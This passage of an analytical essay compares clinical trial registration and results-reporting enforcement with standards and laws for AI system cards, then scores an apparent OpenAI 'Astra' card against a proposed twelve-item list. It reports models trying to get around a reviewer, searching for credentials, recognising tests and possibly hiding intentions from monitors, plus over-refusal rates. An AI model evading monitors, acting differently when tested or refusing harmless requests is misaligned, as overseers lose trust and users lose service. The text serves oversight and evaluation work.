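Registration can reveal an outcome that researchers left out of their article, which a checklist can't do. Before recruiting patients, researchers enter the trial and its planned outcomes in a public database, which records the date and keeps earlier versions of the entry.

A 1997 US law required registration of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases and led to ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that compliance was incomplete and describes the scandals that increased pressure for reform. In 2004, for example, GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

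From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, made registration before enrolment a condition of publishing a trial. A second US law, in 2007, extended the legal duty to register trials and added a duty to publish results. The number of registered trials rose substantially, and ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 316,000 by September 2019.

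Many researchers still ignored the editors' registration requirement, and many journals published their trials anyway. Won and colleagues looked at 171 acupuncture trials published between 2013 and 2017 in journals whose guidelines required registration. Only 48 were registered on time, 30 were registered late, and 93 had no registration that they could find. Large universities did better. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that 64% of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 had been registered in advance.

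The most striking evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

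| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

A likely explanation is that researchers in the earlier trials could measure many things and present the best result as the main one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present those results as the main ones, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

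Kaplan and Irvin also tested some rival explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with another active treatment, which would have made a benefit harder to show. Drug companies also remained involved, providing money or free medication for 23 of the 25 later trials.

But a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because other things changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The institute also became more directly involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show registration caused the change.

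Their tables also show that 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding in 1996 or earlier, before the law that created the registry. These trials were registered before publication but not before they began. Registration could have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the last moment, but it can't explain how they originally chose those outcomes.

The decline also appeared among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or other clinical events. About 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. So the decline isn't explained by the fact that earlier trials more often measured a surrogate, such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can usually change more easily than the risk of death.

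Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoids confusing the effect of registration with other changes over time. Won and colleagues did this with 169 acupuncture trials that stated a primary outcome. They found no association between registration and a significant result, and spin was no less common in registered trials. This is weak evidence against registration, because researchers who register differ from those who don't, and many of the registrations were late. Registration may well have made heart trials more honest, but the fall from 57% to 8% doesn't measure how much.

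The clearest benefit of trial registration is that outsiders can detect outcome switching. Chan and colleagues needed access to ethics committees' files for their Danish study, whereas anyone can look up a registry entry.

### Outside checking

For six weeks in 2015, a group at Oxford checked every trial published in five leading medical journals, all of which were on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). They compared the outcomes reported in each article with those in the protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, in the registry. When they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

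| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
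| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. The articles correctly reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and included 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The 87% is the share of articles that required a letter, not the share with misleading conclusions. One missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the discrepancies affected patients. Thirteen trials (19%) had a more serious fault, which was leaving out a planned primary outcome altogether. The percentages for individual journals rest on small numbers, especially for the BMJ, whose three trials had four primary outcomes in total.

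The journals differed more in how they responded than in their error rates. *Annals* and *The BMJ* published the letters online immediately, and *The BMJ* formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, and its editors left it to the trials' researchers to reply. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

Some editors disagreed with the whole approach. Those at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is important but "not an altar at which to worship", since a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the changes. The *Annals* editors also reviewed some of the disputed articles and found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials.

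Other replies were harder to defend. JAMA and NEJM said they didn't have space for every planned outcome, although articles in both journals had added unplanned ones. JAMA treated errors in registry entries as mainly a matter for registry overseers. NEJM said interested readers could compare the documents, a task that took the Oxford group one to seven hours per trial. It also said it found parts of CONSORT useful but had never required authors to comply with it, although it was listed as an endorsing journal.

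Because the plans were public, COMPare could audit the articles from outside and find the discrepancies. It mostly failed to get the record corrected, since only the editors could correct the articles.

### A legal duty to publish results

The US law of 2007 requires results from the trials it covers to be submitted to ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. The sponsor (the company, university or other body responsible for the trial) must do this within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome.

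For the first ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled this in a detailed rule that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%), and on time or late for 2,686 (64%). The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

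Drug and device companies did better than universities, with about three times the odds of reporting on time after adjustment for other differences. The US government did worst, meeting its own deadline in 31% of the trials it sponsored. Sponsors with many registered trials were much more likely to comply than those with few. Large companies probably have staff to file results, while university researchers have little reason to spend time reporting a disappointing trial.

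DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record of any. When they asked the agency about this in 2018, it replied that its goal was voluntary compliance.

More sponsors have reported since then, although estimates differ. In 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered had no results in the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker that put the figure at 21.5%. Both are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found. But sponsors of older trials have had more time to report late, so the share with no results could fall even if sponsors were no more punctual.

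Compliance is also incomplete in Europe. DeVito and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 49.5% compliance with European Union reporting rules in 2018. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that sponsors still post only 48% of results within the legal time limit and that the European regulator is introducing new enforcement measures. These figures show no sign of progress, though they may not cover the same kinds of trial.

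### What enforcement depended on

Of these reforms, only the checklist seems to have helped without much enforcement, and its effect was slow and partial. The Cochrane review's evidence ran to 2010, 14 years after the checklist's first version, and reporting was still inadequate. A checklist can help without enforcement because many omissions are accidental, and a researcher who forgot to describe the randomisation loses nothing by adding a sentence. But a researcher may benefit from leaving out a bad result, and a reminder does not remove that incentive.

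Trial registration grew when journal editors made it a condition of publication. Researchers need journal articles for their careers, so an editor who refuses an unregistered trial penalizes them without legal action. Won and colleagues' acupuncture trials show how much depends on editors actually refusing. COMPare had no power to refuse publication.

The results law carried large penalties from the start of the new rule, but the FDA rarely used its milder powers and never imposed a fine. The agency first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then reviews the case, and may follow with a formal notice of noncompliance or a fine (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page). TranspariMED counted only eight formal notices sent by May 2026. The FDA sent two more in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). The maximum fine is now $15,107 a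 day (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*).

UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, found that the first five formal notices were highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. Five cases can't show how well a larger programme would work, but they suggest that a credible threat may be enough. UAEM also petitioned the FDA to impose fines. The FDA declined, citing its discretion, but agreed to make its pre-notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

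Pressure from campaigners alone appears less effective. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that after the group contacted 39 sponsors with poor records, their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months. The summary doesn't specify whether this means percentage points, and the analysis had no comparison group.

In March 2026, almost two decades after the law passed, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, a step between a public reminder and a formal notice. TranspariMED, which had recommended this approach, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because similar reminders from European regulators have worked. Other advocates told the *New York Times* that the effort might be mostly symbolic and that the FDA should impose fines.

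The agency moved so slowly partly because the law is hard to apply. FDA staff have to search a trial's files to establish whether the law covers it, which is also why estimates of missing results differ. Companies seem to comply better with duties that the FDA assigns to particular drugs. RAPS's *Study* describes research on follow-up studies that the agency required, or companies promised, when it approved a drug. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten drugs and published most of the results. In those cases the agency and the company know exactly which study is due, and the company still has a product to sell under the agency's supervision.

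Ethics committees also help, because approving a trial leaves a copy of its plan outside the research team. Public funders can also apply pressure. The US National Institutes of Health can withhold grants from researchers who haven't reported earlier trials.

Most of these sources of pressure are missing when an AI company publishes a system card. The company posts the card on its own website, so no editor can reject it for leaving out a baseline rate. It usually pays for its own tests, so no funder can withhold the next grant. Because most safety tests involve no patients, no ethics committee holds a copy of the plan.

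Regulators are the closest potential counterpart, because a law can require a company to disclose results wherever it publishes them. The US experience with trials suggests such a law should let outsiders tell from public information which releases it covers and when each report is due. Otherwise, the regulator could spend years working out which companies have broken the law.

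## Standards and laws for AI release reports

Researchers and government institutes have published several reporting standards for AI tests since 2025. The European Union, California and New York also have laws on what the largest developers must disclose. Suppose a company claims that its new model is safer than the last one. This section examines whether each standard or law would require the company to publish the baseline rate, the number of prompts or tasks, and a confidence interval.

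None of the main standards and laws would require all three, often because of their scope. Many cover a model's capabilities, such as its knowledge of biological weapons. Safety improvement claims are usually about behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request or stays within its permissions.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the voluntary standards. It has 28 criteria in six groups and was developed after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

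| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would confirm or rule out concern, a sample question |
| Test and grading | The number of questions, the scoring method, whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or other graders |
| Getting the model's best performance | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the prompting techniques |
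| Model's results | Average or maximum scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs |
| Comparison | Human scores, or a reason for not having them and another comparison |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusions, the results that would have changed them, any notable disagreements |

The comparison is normally with human experts because these tests are meant to show whether a model knows enough to help someone make a weapon. A report could use the previous model's score as the alternative, but STREAM doesn't require it.

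The first version covers only question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, which are also capabilities. A version for refusals would need new items, such as the over-refusal rate.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three system cards from spring 2025 with the standard. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

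Each company left out something that a competitor included. Google was the only company to give labelled confidence intervals for a virology test by SecureBio, but also the only one to omit the scores of human experts. None of the model cards included a sample question, a full account of how the company prompted the model, or the results that would have changed its conclusions.

The virology test also shows how a change of format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology experiments, when the easier format may have hidden the improvement.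 OpenAI's card did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, and they acknowledge that other readers might disagree with some judgements. The cards are also old now, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

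### Larger surveys of AI reporting

Two other proposals have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's test results that non-experts can read. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that collects published results and flags missing information.

The EvalCards template has a section for safety tests, but no column for a comparison model, the number of prompts or an uncertainty interval. In the example for OLMo 2, a small open model, the safety section contains only a score of 80.6 on one benchmark, with "N.A." in the metric column. A reader would learn less from this than from most system cards. The proposal's best idea is that developers should publish a procedure for challenging their claims, with a named team and deadlines for responding. The researchers who found outcome switching in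 medical journals had no such procedure when editors rejected their letters.

Evaluation Cards is more useful as a survey than as a standard, because it has no mandatory fields. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, and none had a link to a pre-registered plan.

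For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both a developer and an outside evaluator had published results. On average, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers reported none. Some of these settings may appear in documents that the website did not process, so the true figures could be higher.

Outside checks were also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. When different organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the website's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. But they are another reason for developers to rerun the comparison model instead of copying a published score.

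Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including matters that have little to do with safety tests. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. No major developer adequately reported how much its test material overlapped with its training data, although such overlap can inflate safety scores.

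### Guidance from government institutes

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to automated tests in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes adoption of the guide as voluntary. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. It focuses on capabilities, but many of its practices also apply to other behaviour, according to a passage of the draft quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

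In July 2026, institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued joint advice for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It excludes refusal tests, other tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, which together make up almost everything in a typical safety improvement claim.

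Some of the advice would still help with such claims. Evaluators should check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and use the same graders and scoring rules for every model they compare. If they revise a test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" the message-board test on which Astra did much better than Sol, and such a record would show whether the revisions favoured Astra.

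*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, covers tests of alignment and safeguards as well as capabilities, and proposes confidence intervals for almost all of these tests. Evaluators would also disclose the model's settings, how far people checked the automated grading, and any conflicts of interest.

The post discusses intervals for each model's score, so a developer could follow its advice without reporting an interval for the improvement between models. Its proposals are also voluntary.

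### Weaker claims for evidence that nobody can check

Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep a test secret. Publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, and later models might train on published questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that party. Vishwarupe and colleagues add a rule about what a developer may conclude when such an outside review is impossible. Their proposal is for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference.

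| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the researchers provide | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Prompts, code, grading rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Private access, with a public summary and reasons for the secrecy | A strong but qualified claim |
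| Restricted | Nobody outside | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background information only |

Under the restricted tier, a paper could not conclude that a risk is below a threshold or that safeguards are adequate. Google's statement that Gemini 3.8 Flash met its child-safety thresholds is such a conclusion. If no outsider could review the scores, a paper could mention the statement as background but not use it to justify the release.

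The proposal also includes a checklist that would require researchers to state whether they tested the finished product or an earlier version, and which safeguards and monitoring were present. Reviewers would flag any numerical safety claim without a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty. In the paper's invented example of good reporting, refusals on a public set of dangerous requests rise from 71% to 94%, a difference of 23 percentage points with an interval of 19.4 to 26.7. The example includes a baseline rate, which the checklist doesn't require.

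Tying the strength of a claim to outside review is a good rule because it gives developers a reason to grant outsiders access. But the tiers measure only access. A test with 20 badly chosen prompts would be in the top tier if the researchers published everything, so reviewers would still have to judge the test's quality.

The bigger problem is that system cards are not conference papers, so NeurIPS cannot reject them. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of the companies' research, but at launch a company mainly needs customers to believe the card. The confidential panel would also review at most five papers a year at first.

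### The European code of practice

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

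A company that signs has to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The full report must contain:

- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test
- a comparison of scores across versions of the model and test settings
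- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows

The company also has to describe how the model's capabilities and tendencies differ from those of the company's other models on the market. When it updates the report, it must add a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

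The duty to submit all relevant results is the most important of these because it covers tests that a company would prefer not to mention. The random examples would let officials see what the grader counted as a failure. Five examples are far too few to estimate a grader's error rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

The provisions on the Model Report do not mention confidence intervals or the number of prompts. An appendix requires tests to be valid and reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for these figures. Ordinary readers would still not see them, because the full report goes to the AI Office and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* refers only to "high-level summaries" for publication. Google's missing multilingual failure rates might not be in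 the full report either, since the code covers systemic risks and not every breach of a company's content rules.

Under the code, a claim that one model is comparably safe to another has legal consequences. Companies normally need independent outside evaluators to assess a model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions, which apply when the company can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts or has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another one. A model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk also doesn't need a new report every six months.

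A company can therefore avoid outside testing by showing that its model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. This is a claim of no regression, so a small test that finds no significant difference should not be enough.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models only since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

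### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, report the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a format for the results, so a company could comply by describing them in a paragraph of prose.

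SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, the FDA could impose a fine of about that much for a trial result that was 66 days late.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to most safety improvement claims. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban might cover a misleading figure for biological safeguards, but almost certainly not one for over-refusal, bias or deleted files. It is also unclear whether a true statement counts as misleading if the company leaves out the baseline rate.

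New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows the California law but raises the maximum penalty from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for repeat violations.

Whether these laws apply also depends on how much computation a company used to train the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Developers often keep the amount they used secret, so outsiders can't always tell which releases the laws cover. Uncertainty about which trials were covered also slowed enforcement of the US law on clinical trial results.

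Many smaller models fall below the thresholds. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% of the 500 had some safety information. That information was often just a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of any test.

| Rule | Safety claims covered | Baseline rate | Number of prompts | Confidence interval |
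|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological capabilities | Optional | Yes | Yes, or another measure of uncertainty |
| EvalCards | Any | No | No | No |
| Canadian guidance | Any | No | Not explicitly | In almost all cases |
| Three-tier proposal | Those in conference papers | No | If the prompts are public | Yes, or another measure of uncertainty |
| EU code | Systemic risks | Partly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
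| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | No | No | No |

### Consumer-protection and securities law

Ordinary laws against deceiving customers apply to AI companies whatever the size of their models, and regulators have already used them to challenge performance figures. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a program for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor check them.

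In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In tests on general text, the detector was 53% accurate. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

Securities law similarly protects investors from false statements. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, though the claims were unrelated to safety.

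All these cases concerned statements that the regulator believed to be false or unsupported. Most problems in system cards are harder to challenge. "Roughly half as many flags" is true, so a regulator would have to show that leaving out the rates misled customers about something that mattered to their decision. The Texas settlement is still a useful precedent because it required the company to explain its number. A similar order would force a developer to define a failure and describe the test, though not necessarily to disclose the comparison model's rate.

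### Outside audits

An auditor, unlike a reader of a system card, can look for a company's unpublished results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information verify companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would choose their own measures rather than only confirming the company's. Their conclusions would expire once changes to the model or its safeguards undermined them.

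The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

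Even a good audit today would partly depend on the company's honesty. The auditor might also depend on the company for money, because the company being audited usually pays. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking for other ways to pay auditors and creating a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and might gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

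An audit also doesn't guarantee better public reporting. An auditor could confirm that Astra received about half as many severe flags as Sol without publishing either rate. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, reasoning and conclusions, but companies could publish shortened or redacted versions.

Some audits may begin soon. The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that the companies made in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company runs its safety tests as planned but not check any of the figures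 in its launch post. To check a claimed safety improvement, the auditor would also need the complete list of tests the company ran on both models, including the ones it left out of the card.

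## What a credible safety improvement claim should disclose

An auditor can ask a company for its complete list of tests, but a customer has only what the company publishes. No existing rule requires a system card to contain everything a reader needs to judge a claimed improvement. The twelve items proposed below are meant to provide that information. No company or regulator has adopted the list, though most of its items come from existing standards.

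### The list

| Item | What the developer discloses | Fault it guards against | Existing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and scope | The exact behaviour, product and users that the claim covers | Readers take a narrow result for general safety | The claim inventory proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| 2. Comparison model | Its name, version and date, and a fresh run on the same test | An outdated score or a conveniently weak rival | EU code of practice, in part |
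| 3. Configuration | System prompt, reasoning effort, tools and safeguards for both models | The settings produce the gain, not the model | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues; CONSORT |
| 4. Test set | The number and origin of the prompts, and whether the old model's failures shaped the selection | The test targets the old model's weaknesses and misses the new one's | STREAM, in part |
| 5. Plan and full list of tests | The outcomes chosen before the results came in, and every test run, including retired ones | Selective reporting | Trial registration; EU code of practice, in part |
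| 6. Grader | Who or what graded the responses, whether both models had the same grader, and its error rates on each | Grading errors favour one model | STREAM, in part |
| 7. Counts | Failures and prompts for both models, with absolute and relative reductions | A ratio hides a tiny or unknown baseline | CONSORT |
| 8. Uncertainty | A confidence interval for the difference, and the number of comparisons | Chance looks like progress | CONSORT, for the interval |
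| 9. Offsetting outcomes | Over-refusal, unfinished tasks and anything that got worse | The gain has a cost that nobody mentions | CONSORT's guideline on harms |
| 10. Awareness and real use | Signs that each model recognised the test, and failure rates after release | The model behaves well only in tests | The last step of the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* |
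| 11. Testers and access | Who ran the test, what they could see, how long they had, and what the developer withholds | Readers trust evidence that no outsider has checked | Three-tier proposal; STREAM |
| 12. Corrections | A dated log with each old figure beside the new one | Silent changes | EU code of practice, in part |

A developer would answer these questions for each safety improvement it mentions in a summary or launch post, not for every number in the card. The answers belong in the card itself. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information a company publishes elsewhere, because they want readers to have all the evidence in one place.

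It is acceptable to report that something was not measured. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which the researchers state that they did not estimate their grader's error rate or control for evaluation awareness. Readers can then discount the result, instead of having to guess whether these checks were done, as they would if the card didn't mention them.

The list requires rerunning the comparison model because a model's score can change when the test does. OpenAI updated five of its alignment tests less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 7.3% of runs on the new version of the Auto-review test, up from 5% on the old version. If a new model did so in 6% of runs on the new version, it would look worse than Sol when compared with Sol's old score, even though it did better than Sol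 on the same test.

Retired tests are on the list because a company can otherwise drop a test just as its results turn bad. In the Astra card, OpenAI set a good example with two biological design tests that it is replacing. It printed their results a final time alongside those of their replacements, so readers of the next card will have at least one release with results from both sets. OpenAI did not do this for the two prompt-injection tests it dropped from the same card.

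The tradeoff between handling harmful requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals can differ by subject. OpenAI's overview says that Astra is better than Sol at both. On a separate set of biology prompts, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. These results can both be true because the prompts are different, but a biologist choosing between the two models needs the biology figures.

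A credible safety improvement claim should disclose evidence from real use because tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

### The Astra coding simulation

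OpenAI's account of its coding simulation is one of the more complete in the Astra card, so it is a fair example to check against the list.

| Item | Mark | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and scope | Disclosed | The result concerns coding tasks inside OpenAI, with a warning that outside use differs |
| 2. Comparison model | Partly disclosed | GPT-5.6 Sol, rerun on the same tasks, but no version or date |
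| 3. Configuration | Partly disclosed | The production Codex software with each model's own system prompt, but no reasoning effort or list of active safeguards |
| 4. Test set | Disclosed | 54,218 past tasks, with selection rules that have nothing to do with earlier failures |
| 5. Plan and full list of tests | Absent | No statement of when OpenAI chose its outcomes, and no list of every test it ran |
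| 6. Grader | Partly disclosed | The same monitor for both models, but no error rates |
| 7. Counts | Disclosed | Both counts, both rates and the relative reduction; readers can subtract to get the absolute one |
| 8. Uncertainty | Absent | No interval for the difference or number of comparisons in the text |
| 9. Offsetting outcomes | Partly disclosed | Rates for milder flags, and a rise in searches for credentials without a figure; nothing on whether the models finished their tasks |
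| 10. Awareness and real use | Partly disclosed | Detailed figures on awareness, but no comparison with Astra's failure rate in real use |
| 11. Testers and access | Partly disclosed | OpenAI ran the test itself; no mention of an outside check or of what it withholds |
| 12. Corrections | Disclosed | A dated change log, which lists no change to these figures |

OpenAI therefore disclosed four items, partly disclosed six and omitted two. STREAM's scoring system gives one point for each criterion a report satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies, so OpenAI would score seven out of twelve. The total is less informative than the individual marks because it counts a missing version number as heavily as missing error rates for the grader.

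The grader's error rates are the most important gap, because Astra's written reasoning gives the monitor less information than Sol's does. OpenAI warned in June, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that simulating deployment may miss some misbehaviour if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

OpenAI could check whether hidden reasoning explains the improvement by regrading the same turns with a monitor that sees only the models' actions. In the card's monitorability tests, this kind of monitor did better on Astra than on Sol, though flaws in the tests explain some of the difference. If Astra still received about half as many flags as Sol, hidden reasoning would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

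The card also doesn't report the share of tasks each model completed. A model that stops early, or asks the user before every step, has fewer chances to overstep. Astra's strong results on coding tests make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the completion rates.

OpenAI already has most of what it needs to provide evidence from real use. It monitors how its own staff use Astra, and its method includes a comparison with real traffic after release. The card's change log lists no such comparison.

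The comparison would be worth publishing because such forecasts are sometimes far off. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. In the coding simulation, Sol's rate of severe flags was 2.1 times Astra's, so a typical error affecting only one model could account for much of the difference. An error that affected both equally would cancel out, which makes the comparison between models more reliable than either rate alone.

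When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4's work on internal coding tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in its actual work. A judge model mistook the simulated records for real ones 49.5% of the time, compared with 42.6% for Astra's, so Astra's simulation may have been slightly easier to recognise as a simulation.

### The claim in one sentence

With the baseline, the counts, an interval and the scope, OpenAI's launch-day statement that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol could read:

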